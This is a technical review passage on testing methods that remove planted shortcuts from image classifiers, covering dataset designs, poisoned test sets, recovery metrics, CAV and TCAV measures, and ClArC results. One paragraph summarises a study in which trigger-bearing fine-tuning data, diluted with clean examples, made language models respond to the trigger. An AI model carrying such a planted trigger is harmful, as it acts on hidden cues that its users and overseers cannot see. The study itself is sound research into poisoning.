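Delzer and Bender wanted a strong correlation with a few counterexamples in every dataset. They used two classes of equal size, A and B, and made a symmetric and an asymmetric version of most datasets. These are the shares of the whole training set:

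| Version | A without artifact | A with artifact | B without artifact | B with artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
| Asymmetric | 25% | 25% | 49% | 1% |

In the symmetric version, 98% of class B and 2% of class A carry the artifact, so both its presence and its absence indicate the class. A model that used only the artifact would be right 98% of the time. In the asymmetric version, 96% of examples with the artifact belong to class A, but only 66% of those without it belong to class B. The rule "A if the artifact is present, otherwise B" is right for 74% of examples, so a model has to learn valid features to do better. The uncorrected models had higher average group accuracy on the asymmetric versions, as one would expect.

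The asymmetric version is close to the one-class design at a rate of 50%, with a few counterexamples added. The number of counterexamples depends on the size of the dataset. Delzer and Bender used 800 images for training and 200 for validation, so each 1% group had eight training images and two validation images. They chose such small numbers because earlier tests of group-based methods had hundreds of training examples in the rare groups. However, this makes validation accuracy a very coarse guide for choosing settings, since a single image from a rare group moves that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over the four groups by 12.5.

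In some of their datasets, whether an image has the artifact depends on how the artifact is defined. Every face in one dataset has a watermark of varying opacity, and Delzer and Bender count the watermark as present when its opacity exceeds one half. The 98% is then the share of a class on one side of this threshold, though images just above and just below it look almost the same.

### Which methods each design leaves out

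Group-based methods need examples in every combination of class and artifact. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest loss, which it can't do for a group with no members. Deep Feature Reweighting uses a balanced set whose size is limited by the smallest group. In the 98-to-2 data, that set has eight images per group, or 32 in total. If only one class carries the artifact, the other classes have no examples with it and neither method can run as intended. Flipped labels also cause a problem for Group DRO, because the relabelled images form their own group. If the model does badly on that group, the method pushes the model to fit the wrong labels more closely.

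Methods that use a concept activation vector (CAV) need at least one class that contains examples both with and without the artifact. The simplest CAV is the average activation of examples with the artifact minus the average of those without. If every melanoma had a timestamp and no other image did, this difference would also contain everything that distinguishes melanomas from other lesions, so suppressing it would remove valid evidence. If 1% of melanomas have a timestamp, the CAV can be computed from melanomas alone, but the average for those with timestamps then comes from about 36 images.

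Relabelled images can spoil the comparison in a less obvious way. In the green-box experiment, the images labelled class 1 include class 0 birds with a box and class 1 birds without one. Comparing the images with and without a box therefore also picks up the difference between the two kinds of bird. Bareeva and colleagues avoided this by generating images of class 0 birds with and without the box.

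| Design | Probability of the class given the artifact | Group-based methods | CAV-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of one class | 100% | No, the other classes never carry the artifact | Yes |
| All of one class | 100% | No | No |
| Part of one class, labels flipped | 100% for the new label | No | Only if the comparison uses the original class |
| Noisy symbols on X-rays | 50% to 90% for a diagnosis in 10% to 50% of patients | Yes | Yes |
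| 98 to 2, symmetric | 98% | Yes, but two groups are tiny | Yes, but with few examples on one side |
| 98 to 2, asymmetric | 96% | Yes, but one group is tiny | Yes, class A is evenly divided |

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation can work even when the artifact and the class always appear together. It edits each image until the model changes its prediction, and a teacher, either a person or an unbiased model, judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training set with its original label, supplying a missing counterexample. Delzer and Bender describe the method as the only one in their comparison that can run when the correlation is perfect. A penalty on marked pixels, as in *Right for the Right Reasons*, doesn't need examples of every combination of class and artifact either, but it does need masks that mark those pixels.

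Invariant risk minimisation is designed to find features that predict the label equally well in several training environments, such as data from different hospitals. If the evaluator plants the shortcut at the same strength in every environment, it looks as stable as a valid feature, and the method has no basis for rejecting it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* therefore uses two training environments in which the shortcut has different strengths, and a test environment in which its correlation with the label is reversed.

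An evaluator who wants to compare all these methods has to plant an artifact that meets the requirements of the most demanding one. Delzer and Bender put examples in every group for this reason, whereas the original tests of the ClArC methods had left one group empty. Filling every group also makes the test less like the natural case in which no counterexamples are available.

### Why one rate and one training run are not enough

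Models often rely more on a shortcut when more training examples contain it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a coloured square to a growing share of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10 and trained the same small network from scratch each time. As the share rose, the network did worse on ships with the square. It also did worse on dogs without the square, presumably because it had fewer plain dogs to learn from. A high rate can therefore reduce how well the model learns the valid features as well as strengthen the shortcut, and testers may blame a correction method for both effects. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a related pattern, that networks learn a shortcut more easily the more closely it follows the label.

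How much a correction method appears to help can also depend on how strongly the shortcut correlates with the class. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, varied this correlation in the training data. They found that its strength affected how much the models relied on the misleading feature, and that correction methods improved classification when the correlation was strong. A test at one rate can't show how much the same method would help at another, so tests should cover several rates. These should include zero, as in the ten models trained for *ICON decomposition* (2026), where the artifact appears in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images.

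Reliance on a shortcut may not rise steadily with the share of altered examples, which is another reason to test a series of shares. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on altered examples that all shared a trigger. In several of their experiments, the altered examples had little or no effect by themselves, but diluting them with similar unaltered examples made the models respond to the trigger. When the training set's size was fixed, the effect was strongest at intermediate shares of altered data and nearly vanished at very low and very high shares. Dilution also strengthened the effect in a small image classifier.

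They propose that training can't separate the trigger from the task when every example contains both, and that unaltered examples provide the needed contrast. Most planted shortcuts differ from this setting because the labels stay correct and the other classes already provide some contrast. Still, raising the rate towards 100% of a class removes the contrast within that class, and the model may then predict the label from the valid features, as the networks in the TCAV experiment mostly did for cabs.

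Clarke and colleagues in most cases averaged over at least three random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run. The height and position of the peak still varied between repeats. Delzer and Bender trained one uncorrected model per dataset and applied every method to it, which makes the comparison between methods fair but doesn't show whether the ranking would hold for another model trained on the same data.

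Pahde and colleagues report standard errors of about one percentage point for the accuracies on ISIC 2019. A test set of about 2,500 images would alone produce errors of that size, so the reported errors probably do not include variation between training runs. In a planted test, the seed should change both which examples receive the artifact and the network's initial weights. With only 36 timestamps, a few landing on dark backgrounds could noticeably change how much the network relies on the timestamps.

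## Building the test sets and measuring reliance on the artifact

The most direct way to measure a model's reliance on the artifact, before and after correction, is to add the artifact to test images and count how many predictions get worse. Other measures are based on the network's internals, and some of them suggest that a correction succeeded or failed when the predictions don't support that conclusion.

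### Clean and poisoned test sets

In the standard design, the clean and poisoned test sets are two versions of the same held-out images. They differ only in the artifact, so any difference in accuracy comes from it. Pahde and colleagues use the same design for ECGs in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* and call the poisoned version "attacked". If the program places the artifact at random, it should do so once and save the result, so that every correction method is tested on the same images.

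The uncorrected model has to lose accuracy on the poisoned set, or there is nothing to correct. In *From Hope to Safety*, all nine uncorrected models with planted artifacts lose between 14 and 41 points. A small loss makes the rest of the test nearly useless, because shrinking a five-point gap by one point looks like a 20% improvement.

Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the artifact covering valid evidence, as Pahde and colleagues warn in *Reveal to Revise*. Testing a model trained on unaltered data on the poisoned set shows how large this effect is. The pattern of errors also helps, because reliance on the artifact shifts predictions to the artifact's class, whereas covering the lesion should cause more varied mistakes. Adebayo and colleagues confirm reliance with a score that counts only shifts to the artifact's class, so covered evidence affects it less than it affects accuracy.

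Poisoned accuracy also has a floor that depends on the class proportions. In ISIC 2019, a model that relies completely on the artifact and calls every poisoned image a melanoma still scores about 18%. With two classes of equal size, such a model scores 50%, which in ISIC 2019 would indicate only partial reliance.

### When the clean and poisoned sets agree

In some designs, the paired comparison misses the shortcut entirely. Suppose almost all training images in class A have the artifact and almost none in class B do, as in the symmetric 98-to-2 datasets. A model might learn to predict A if the artifact is present and B otherwise. It then labels every image B on the clean set and every image A on the poisoned set. If the classes are equally large, its accuracy is 50% on both sets, even though adding the artifact changes every prediction.

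A test set with the correlation reversed, so that the artifact appears on every B and no A, reveals this model's reliance on the artifact. The table compares this model with two other hypothetical models, assuming that the valid features give the right answer 90% of the time.

| What the model does | Clean | Poisoned | Reversed | Average group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers A if the artifact is present, otherwise B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
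| Answers A if the artifact is present, otherwise uses valid features | 90% | 50% | 45% | 70% | 0% |
| Always uses valid features | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The last two columns come from splitting the test images by class and artifact, which here gives four groups: A with and without the artifact, and B with and without it. Average group accuracy is the mean of the four accuracies, and worst group accuracy is the lowest. An evaluator can get all four groups by splitting the clean and poisoned test sets by class. An advantage of planted artifacts is that the poisoned test set has the artifact on every available image of every class, whereas in a natural dataset the group that contradicts the shortcut may have only a handful of test images. Worst group accuracy is still noisy if a class is rare.

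A reversed test set produces the largest drops in performance. In the chest X-ray example, the symbols lowered a network's AUC from 0.872 to 0.001. Such a test is good for detecting reliance on the artifact but gives a poor estimate of the harm in use, because no hospital would mark patients in exactly the reverse of the training pattern.

Sometimes the artifact can't be added or removed, as when *ICON decomposition* tested whether a model that estimates age from brain scans relied on traits such as sex or income. It used two test sets drawn from the same pool of participants, with matching age distributions. One set balanced the trait within every two-year age band, which removed its correlation with age, and the other kept the natural correlation. A model that uses the trait as a stand-in for age should do worse on the balanced set. For the six traits that could be tested, the average errors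 on the two sets differed by less than 0.07 years. Employment status couldn't be balanced because the youngest bands contained no retired people.

### How much of the lost accuracy a correction recovers

In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues wrote the text "Clever Hans" on 10% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019. Their uncorrected ResNet-18 scored 89.5% on the clean test set and 35.6% on the poisoned one, a gap of 53.9 points. They then fine-tuned its final layers with the penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons*, which uses masks of the text. The corrected network scored 84.8% on clean images and 75.7% on poisoned ones.

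Let C be the uncorrected model's clean accuracy, P its poisoned accuracy, and P′ the poisoned accuracy after correction. The share of the gap recovered is

(P′ − P) / (C − P) = (75.7 − 35.6) / (89.5 − 35.6) = 40.1 / 53.9 ≈ 74%.

Correction lowered clean accuracy by 4.7 points, from 89.5% to 84.8%. Pahde and colleagues also fine-tuned the uncorrected network for the same ten passes through the data, so extra training alone can't explain the improvement.

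Measuring the correction by the corrected model's own gap counts lost clean accuracy as progress. That gap is 84.8 − 75.7 = 9.1 points, compared with the original 53.9, so the correction would appear to have closed 83% of it. A result from *From Hope to Safety* shows how misleading this calculation can be. The artifact was the message hidden in the last bits of melanoma images, and the method was projective ClArC, which suppresses the artifact's direction in the activations. A ResNet-18 went from 81.8% to 60.8% on clean images and from 56.8% to 59.9% on poisoned ones. Its gap shrank by 96%, from 25.0 points to 0.9, mostly because clean accuracy fell. The method recovered only 12% of the accuracy lost to the artifact.

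The opposite mistake is to look only at clean accuracy. The uncorrected VGG-16 in *Reveal to Revise* classified nearly every image containing the text as melanoma, so its accuracy on poisoned images was only 19.1%. After correction with CDEP, another penalty that uses masks, its poisoned accuracy was 18.9%, while its clean accuracy stayed at 86.9%. Someone who saw only the clean result would have correctly concluded that the correction did no harm, but might then have deployed a model that still relied heavily on the text.

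The table gives all the results for the text in ISIC 2019. The last column is the share of each network's heatmap relevance that falls on the text.

| Network and method | Clean | Poisoned | Gap recovered | Relevance on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, uncorrected | 86.9% | 19.1% | | 76.3% |
| *Right for the Right Reasons* | 85.4% | 32.4% | 20% | 12.0% |
| CDEP | 86.9% | 18.9% | 0% | 78.4% |
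| Projective ClArC | 85.4% | 19.1% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Augmentive ClArC | 88.9% | 21.0% | 3% | 75.5% |
| ResNet-18, uncorrected | 89.5% | 35.6% | | 37.6% |
| *Right for the Right Reasons* | 84.8% | 75.7% | 74% | 16.9% |
| CDEP | 87.9% | 59.4% | 44% | 22.2% |
| Projective ClArC | 89.1% | 34.4% | −2% | 33.6% |
| Augmentive ClArC | 88.9% | 45.3% | 18% | 38.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, uncorrected | 90.8% | 30.2% | | 63.9% |
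| *Right for the Right Reasons* | 89.8% | 65.9% | 59% | 24.6% |
| Projective ClArC | 90.5% | 29.8% | −1% | 62.5% |
| Augmentive ClArC | 87.3% | 79.4% | 81% | 65.6% |

No method worked well on the VGG-16. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the text's signal was too strong in this network, and that retraining only the last layer wasn't enough for the network to learn another way to classify the lesions. The failure may therefore be due as much to the fine-tuning procedure as to the methods.

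Plain accuracy can also hide changes in individual classes. Augmentive ClArC raised the VGG-16's clean accuracy by two points but lowered the model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 79.0% to 76.5%. In a dataset with such unequal classes, a method can gain accuracy on common conditions while losing it on rarer ones.

### The share of heatmap relevance on the artifact

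A heatmap assigns each pixel a number, its relevance, for how much it contributed to a prediction. *Reveal to Revise* computes these numbers with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the network's output. As Anders and colleagues describe it, each neuron passes all its relevance to its inputs, roughly in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 8, they receive 6 and 2. Because the total stays the same from layer to layer, an evaluator can lay the artifact's mask over the heatmap and calculate the share of relevance inside it.

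This share needs to be compared with what a uniform heatmap would give. Text that covers 5% of the image would then get 5% of the relevance, so 12%, though it sounds low, is more than twice the reference value. For brightness changes and hidden messages, the mask covers the whole image and the share is always 100%, so Pahde and colleagues leave it out for the brightened X-rays in *Navigating Neural Space*.

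Even for localized artifacts, the measured relevance can be a poor guide to how much the artifact affects the predictions. Augmentive ClArC raised the EfficientNet-B0's poisoned accuracy from 30.2% to 79.4%, the best result in the table, while the relevance on the text rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%. Pahde and colleagues think this is because the method encourages the network to develop other ways of reaching the answer but doesn't penalise use of the artifact. The network may still respond to the text even when the text doesn't determine the predicted class.

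The VGG-16 results show the reverse. The penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons* cut the relevance on the text from 76.3% to 12.0%, yet poisoned accuracy reached only 32.4%. Judged by heatmaps alone, this would have been one of the study's most successful corrections. But the penalty discourages sensitivity at the same pixels where relevance is then measured, so the two aren't independent. Anders and colleagues raise a related concern about all methods that add explanations to the training objective. Earlier work had shown that a model can be altered to produce almost any heatmap without changing its predictions, so a better heatmap does not guarantee that the model has stopped using the artifact.

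### Concept activation vectors and the true direction

A layer with m neurons turns each image into a list of m activations, which is a point in an m-dimensional space. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in this space that is supposed to lead from images without the artifact to images with it. If the direction is wrong, the correction methods and measures of reliance that use it are unreliable.

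There are two common ways to compute a CAV. The older one trains a linear classifier, often a support vector machine, to tell the activations of images with the artifact from those without, and takes the classifier's weights as the direction. The other uses the covariance between each neuron's activation and the artifact label. For an image x with activations a(x) and label t, which is 1 if the artifact is present and 0 if not, the vector is

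h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄),

where ā and t̄ are averages over all the images. With yes-or-no labels, this points in the same direction as the difference between the two groups' average activations.

The two methods can give quite different answers, because the direction that best separates two groups may not be the direction from one to the other. For example, in a layer with two neurons, the artifact might raise the first neuron by 1 and leave the second unchanged, while variation in skin tone moves both up or down equally. A classifier does best by subtracting the second neuron from the first, which cancels the skin tone and separates the groups perfectly. Its direction is (1, −1), 45 degrees from the artifact's true direction, (1, 0). The difference of averages gives (1, 0) if skin tone is unrelated to the artifact. Pahde and colleagues ran simulations of this kind and found that the classifier-based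 CAV turned away from the artifact's direction as they rotated the noise, while the correlation-based CAV did not.

Planting an artifact lets us test whether this matters in a real network. The difference in a layer's activations between an image with the artifact and the same image without it is the artifact's true effect at that layer. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the CAV and this difference, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The calculation needs paired inputs, which are rarely available for natural artifacts.

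In *From Hope to Safety*, the correlation-based concept activation vectors (CAVs) of a VGG-16 had alignments above 90% (less than about 26 degrees off) with the average change in activations for hidden messages, timestamps and brightness. The classifier-based CAVs stayed below 60% (more than about 53 degrees off). Alignments with the change in each individual image were lower for every kind of CAV, though those of the correlation-based CAVs were often twice as high as the rest.

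Two natural checks on a CAV would not have revealed the difference. The first is a heatmap of where the CAV locates its concept in the image. On all three planted artifacts, these heatmaps looked equally sensible for every kind of CAV. The second is a test of how well the CAV separates images with the artifact from images without it. *Navigating Neural Space* measured this for every convolutional layer of a VGG-16, and the classifier-based CAVs separated the images better even though they pointed in worse directions. Choosing the CAV with the best classification score may therefore mean choosing one with a worse direction.

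An evaluator could also use a CAV to build a poisoned test set when the artifact can't be inserted as pixels, as with a water jet that researchers planted by selecting photographs. Augmentive ClArC, from Anders and colleagues, moves the activations of training images along the CAV until they reach the average level of images with the artifact. The evaluator could do the same to test images and see how the predictions change. However, if the correction method and the test use the same CAV, the test is circular. It only confirms that the model now ignores that direction, so a correction based on a direction 53 degrees off would pass as easily as one based on a good direction. The shifted activations may also be unlike those of any real image. It would be sensible to try the procedure first on an artifact that can be inserted as pixels, and check that both kinds of poisoning lower accuracy by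 about the same amount.

### TCAV scores

TCAV asks in which direction the artifact pushes a prediction. For each image that has the artifact, it computes how the model's output would change if the activations moved a very small step along the CAV. The score is the share of images for which the output would rise:

TCAV = (number of artifact images with ∇f · h > 0) / (number of artifact images),

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. A score of 1 means that the step raises the output on every image, and a score of 0 that it never does. At 0.5 the artifact has no consistent direction of influence, which is what one would hope for after a correction. A score near 0 is not a success, because the model then treats the artifact as evidence against the class.

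The TCAV score counts only the sign of each change in the output, not its size. A step that raises the output trivially on every image gives 1, while one that raises it by a large amount on half the images and lowers it by a large amount on the other half gives 0.5. Results in *From Hope to Safety* come close to both cases. After augmentive ClArC, an EfficientNet-B0 had 71.4% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures and 69.9% on pictures with timestamps, so the timestamp hardly mattered any more, but its TCAV score was still 0.90. An uncorrected VGG-16 lost 25 percentage points of accuracy when the timestamp was added, and its TCAV score was 0.63. Judged by TCAV alone, the uncorrected network looks better. *From Hope to Safety* acknowledges this limitation and reports magnitudes separately.

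The mismatch may also occur because the gradient describes the effect of a very small change in the activations, while a real timestamp changes them a lot.

Errors in the CAV also carry over to the TCAV score. In a simulation in *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues built a linear model that was insensitive to the artifact, so the correct score was 0.5. With a classifier-based CAV, the model's apparent sensitivity could be positive or negative, depending on the angle of the noise. They also tested three networks on their version of *FunnyBirds*, where a network has to use the body part that defines each class, so its score should be as far from 0.5 as possible. Correlation-based CAVs gave the maximum distance on all three networks, while classifier-based CAVs fell short on two. After correcting a model, Pahde and colleagues avoided this source of error by replacing the CAV with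 the true change in activations for each image, which they could compute because the artifact was planted.

### Measures that flag an artifact the model never learned

A measure should rise when a model relies on the artifact and stay near zero when it doesn't. In August 2026, *ICON decomposition* tested several measures for both properties. The researchers removed the 795 ISIC images that already showed the black circle of a microscope, then trained ten VGG-16 networks, each with an artificial circle on a different percentage of the melanoma images, from 0% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points.

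They measured each network's reliance by its accuracy on a test set with the same share of circles as its training data, minus its accuracy on the clean test set. This difference rose steadily from 0.2 points at a rate of 10% to 7.0 points at 90%. The differences look small because the measure uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the nine classes, and only the melanoma images differ between the two test sets. A rise of 7.0 points in the average therefore means a rise of roughly 60 points on melanomas. At a rate of 10%, only one melanoma in ten has a circle, so even complete reliance couldn't add more than about 1.1 points. Part of the steady rise therefore comes from the growing share of circles in the test sets. The measure also shows only how much the circle helps when it appears on melanomas, as in training, and not how much it harms accuracy when it appears on a benign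 mole. A test set with a circle in every image would have measured that harm, and would have been the same for all ten networks.

The next test used only the network that had never seen a circle in training. The researchers examined it with test images, raising the correlation between the circle and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. One of the measures was a linear probe, a simple model that predicts from a layer's activations whether the artifact is present. Better predictions are supposed to mean that the artifact is more important. As the correlation rose, the probe's score for the circle rose too, to as much as 12% of the total importance across all the artifacts and classes. This happened because the network's last layers represent melanoma, so if nearly every melanoma in the test images has a circle, the probe can predict the circle from the melanoma.

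TCAV scores did no better. For both classifier-based and correlation-based CAVs, they stayed high and drifted without a clear pattern. Good alignment doesn't solve this problem because a CAV can accurately represent an artifact that the network doesn't use in its decisions. TCAV ignores the magnitude of the sensitivity, so a very slight sensitivity along the CAV is enough to produce a high score.

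A second experiment gave similar results. The researchers added timestamps to images with circles and examined a network that had learned to use circles but had never seen a timestamp. Across sets of test images, the correlation-based score for the timestamp stayed at about 9% of the total, while the classifier-based score varied between 0.5% and 11%.

ICON, the method the paper proposes, considers all the labelled artifacts and the class together and estimates how much of the variation in a layer each one explains. Where two of them overlap, it assigns the shared part to the stronger one. In both experiments, it attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the unlearned artifact. Across the ten networks, its figure for the circle at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. On simulated images for which the researchers could calculate the right answer, its errors were 0.34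 and 0.22 in the two hidden layers they examined, against 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. At the output, an ordinary regression method was very slightly better.

These results warrant some caution. The 43% is a share of only the variation that the labelled artifacts and classes explain, and they left about 80% or more of the variation unexplained in the hidden layers of the two networks with detailed results. The rule for overlaps reduces false alarms, but it could also hide a real shortcut that is closely tied to the class. The test in which ICON rose with reliance used images with a correlation of only 0.30. The researchers also assume that a network that never saw a circle can't depend on one. This is plausible but not certain, because a large black border might disturb any network. Adding the circle to clean images and checking whether the predictions changed would have settled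 the question.

With a planted artifact, an evaluator can avoid much of the trouble by putting the artifact on a random half of the images in each class. The artifact is then almost uncorrelated with the class in the images used for measurement, so a probe can't infer one from the other. But a network can still encode an artifact without using it. The circle showed up in the early layers of the network that had never learned it, because it was in the picture.

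### Whether explanations reveal a planted shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues had found similar false alarms in heatmaps. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They then scored how similar each heatmap was to an ideal one that highlights only the artifact, with scores close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. For the tag on dog photographs, the simplest kind of heatmap scored 0.71 in models that relied on the tag and 0.76 in models that did not. A tag is a sharp, high-contrast object, and heatmaps tend to highlight it whether or not it affects the model's answer.

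None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. A person who doesn't know what to look for has only images without the artifact, and on those images the researchers couldn't conclusively tell the two kinds of model apart with any of the explanations they tried.

The explanations helped little in their user study. On a scale from 1 (definitely would not recommend the model) to 5 (definitely would), the median rating for a model that relied on the artifact was 4 without any explanation and 3 with most explanations. Only TCAV helped the warned participants, lowering their median to 2. Adebayo and colleagues also found TCAV more trustworthy than heatmaps on false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with the ICON results. The findings probably differ because Adebayo and colleagues didn't vary how strongly the artifact correlated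 with the class in the images used for measurement.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* criticizes the similarity score. In a toy task, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known artifacts, compared with 1.000 for perfect heatmaps, so a high score may mean very little. The paper instead proposes training 100 models that rely on an artifact and 100 that don't, then training a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model produced it. On simple drawn shapes with a small square as the artifact, the classifier was right 80% of the time from heatmaps and 89% from lists of the most influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing.

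Its accuracy depended heavily on which image was being explained. Heatmaps identified the model about 90% of the time for images with the square, but only 59% of the time for images from other classes without it. For the latter, the influential training images still identified the model 86% of the time. However, training 200 models for each artifact takes so much work that few evaluators of correction methods could do it with large photographs.

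Computing the internal measures on a single model trained without the artifact takes much less compute. If that model's heatmaps put 15% of their relevance on a freshly pasted tag, then 15% in a corrected model does not indicate that the correction failed.

### A minimum set of measures

When the internal measures and the poisoned test set disagree, the poisoned test set should normally decide, since it records what the model does when the artifact appears. The internal measures are still useful for finding out why a correction failed. A report on a planted test should give at least the following:

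- Accuracy on the clean and poisoned test sets for the uncorrected model, each corrected model and a model trained on unaltered data, along with the score for always predicting the artifact's class.
- The share of the gap recovered and the clean accuracy lost, as separate numbers.
- Accuracy for each class with and without the artifact, including the worst group. This is essential if the artifact's absence is also a clue.
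- The share of images from other classes that move into the artifact's class when the artifact is added, which helps to separate reliance from covered evidence.
- At least one internal measure, with its value for the model trained on unaltered data. For a localized artifact, this can be the relevance inside the mask, together with the mask's share of the image. For an unlocalized one, it can be the model's sensitivity along the true change in activations, with its size as well as its sign.
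- The alignment of the CAV with the true direction, if the correction method uses a CAV.
- The spread of all these results over several training runs.

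## Testing methods that penalise or remove the artifact inside the model

*From Hope to Safety* notes that removing poisoned images from a dataset usually means retraining from scratch. The methods in this section instead change how the trained network responds to the artifact, with at most a few rounds of fine-tuning. RRR and CDEP act on the input image and need masks, while A-ClArC, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC act on the activations of one layer and need only artifact labels.

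### Penalising the masked pixels

RRR, short for *Right for the Right Reasons*, is the penalty that Ross and colleagues tried on Decoy MNIST. Fine-tuning with RRR minimises

L = L_class + λ Σᵢ (mᵢ · ∂ log f(x) / ∂xᵢ)²,

where L_class is the ordinary classification loss, mᵢ is 1 if pixel i belongs to the artifact and 0 if it doesn't, and log f(x) is the sum of the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. The derivative measures how much the prediction would change if pixel i became slightly brighter. For each training image, the program computes this derivative for every pixel, drops the pixels outside the mask, and adds up the squares of the rest. The number λ sets how much classification accuracy the training may give up to make that sum smaller.

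The derivative only describes the effect of small changes to pixels, whereas a timestamp turns skin-coloured pixels black or white. A network can be almost insensitive to slight changes in the text's shade and still give a different answer when the text is missing. This may partly explain why, on the VGG-16 with the "Clever Hans" text, RRR reduced the heatmap relevance so much more than it restored the accuracy.

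Contextual Decomposition Explanation Penalization (CDEP) uses the same masks but replaces the derivative with an importance score. It tracks the contribution of the masked pixels through the network separately from that of the other pixels, which splits each output into a part β from the artifact and a remainder γ. The penalty grows with the size of β. In principle β captures the artifact's whole contribution, but the split depends on rules for dividing the network's nonlinear steps. Pahde and colleagues used CDEP alongside RRR and the ClArC methods in *Reveal to Revise* but left it out of their later comparisons, so there is less evidence about it than about the other methods.

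### Shifting activations along the artifact's direction

Anders and colleagues designed A-ClArC (augmentive) and P-ClArC (projective) around a single formula. Let a be an image's activations at the chosen layer, v the CAV scaled to length 1, and z a reference point. Both methods replace a with

a′ = a + v (v · (z − a)).

This sets the activation along v to the reference point's level and leaves activations at right angles to v unchanged. Suppose v is (1, 0) and an image has activations (2, 5). If images with the artifact average 6 along v and clean images average 1, A-ClArC changes the activations to (6, 5) and P-ClArC changes them to (1, 5).

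A-ClArC adds the artifact to the activations during fine-tuning:

1. Collect the layer's activations for images with and without the artifact, and compute the CAV.
2. Set z to the average activation of the images that have the artifact.
3. Freeze all layers up to and including the chosen one.
4. Continue training the later layers on the shifted activations, with the original labels.

Images of every class now seem to contain the artifact, so it no longer helps to tell the classes apart. Anders and colleagues chose to add the artifact because this is often easier to model than removing it. For example, an opaque watermark destroys the pixels underneath, and no formula can recover them.

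The original A-ClArC algorithm applies the shift at random with a chosen probability, whereas *From Hope to Safety* describes adding it to all samples. If every activation has the same level along v, that level can act as a constant in the linear layer that follows, and the loss does not push the layer's weight on v towards zero. Mixing shifted and unshifted activations avoids this, because the layer then has to produce the same output at both levels.

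P-ClArC removes the artifact when the model is in use and requires no training. It sets z to the average activation of the clean images, so each image loses whatever it had along v beyond the usual clean level. If the next step is linear, with weights w and bias b, the correction amounts to a change in those numbers:

w′ = w − (w · v) v and b′ = b + (w · v)(v · z).

Anders and colleagues state the method's main assumption, that the network represents everything else in directions at right angles to v. Under this assumption, clean images hardly vary along v, so the correction barely changes them. If the assumption fails, the correction also removes valid information, and clean accuracy can fall sharply because the later layers are not retrained to adapt.

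They illustrate both methods with a two-dimensional example. The height of each point separates two classes, and an artifact moves some points of class A to the right. A logistic regression trained on these points classifies all of them correctly, but its boundary is tilted because it also uses the horizontal position. Moving some points of class B to the right by the same amount and continuing training returns the boundary almost to its original angle. Projecting out the horizontal direction makes the model ignore it completely, but leaves the boundary closer to class A than to class B. Using the average of all class A points as the reference point instead would move the boundary towards the middle, but would also change the model's outputs for clean points.

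### Penalising the gradient along that direction

A-ClArC only encourages the later layers to rely on other features. RR-ClArC, which *From Hope to Safety* introduced, directly penalises their sensitivity to the artifact. It combines the RRR penalty with a CAV h:

L_RR = (∇ₐ f̃(a) · h)²,

where f̃ is the part of the network after the chosen layer. The product inside the brackets is the change in the output, per unit of distance, as the activations move along h. Fine-tuning minimises the classification loss plus λ times this term, and the layers up to the chosen one stay frozen because h would no longer represent the artifact if they changed.

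With several classes, the program has to combine the outputs into one number before taking the gradient. Adding them up can hide the artifact's effect. If moving along h raises the output for melanoma by 2 and lowers two other outputs by 1 each, the sum doesn't change and the penalty is zero. RR-ClArC therefore multiplies each output by +1 or −1, chosen at random for each image. On average, the penalty then equals the sum of the squared effects, here 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The program can also penalise a single class, so the others can still use related features.

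For a VGG-16, A-ClArC takes as long as ordinary fine-tuning, RR-ClArC about 20% longer and RRR about 73% longer. RRR takes longer than RR-ClArC because it computes gradients all the way back to the pixels, while RR-ClArC stops at the chosen layer.

### Hidden messages, brightness and timestamps

Dreyer and colleagues compared RRR and the three ClArC methods in *From Hope to Safety* (AAAI 2024). They trained a VGG-16, a ResNet-18 and an EfficientNet-B0 on each of three poisoned datasets. They brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group, hid a message in 8% of melanoma images (12.5% for the ResNet-18), and put a timestamp on half of the tench pictures and on the relabelled pictures from other classes.

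They then fine-tuned every network for ten epochs (passes through the training data), including the uncorrected networks and those to be corrected later with P-ClArC. The ClArC methods used correlation-based CAVs from the last convolutional layer. The researchers tried many values of λ for RRR and RR-ClArC and picked the best on validation data. A-ClArC and P-ClArC have no such setting, which gives the two penalty methods some advantage.

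These are the VGG-16's accuracies on the clean and poisoned test sets:

| Method | Brightness, clean | Brightness, poisoned | Hidden message, clean | Hidden message, poisoned | Timestamp, clean | Timestamp, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 78.8% | 49.8% | 76.2% | 34.9% | 68.7% | 43.5% |
| RRR | 78.8% | 49.8% | 76.7% | 42.8% | 68.6% | 49.6% |
| P-ClArC | 78.9% | 77.4% | 75.1% | 49.0% | 68.3% | 62.6% |
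| A-ClArC | 77.8% | 69.0% | 75.2% | 49.5% | 67.7% | 60.9% |
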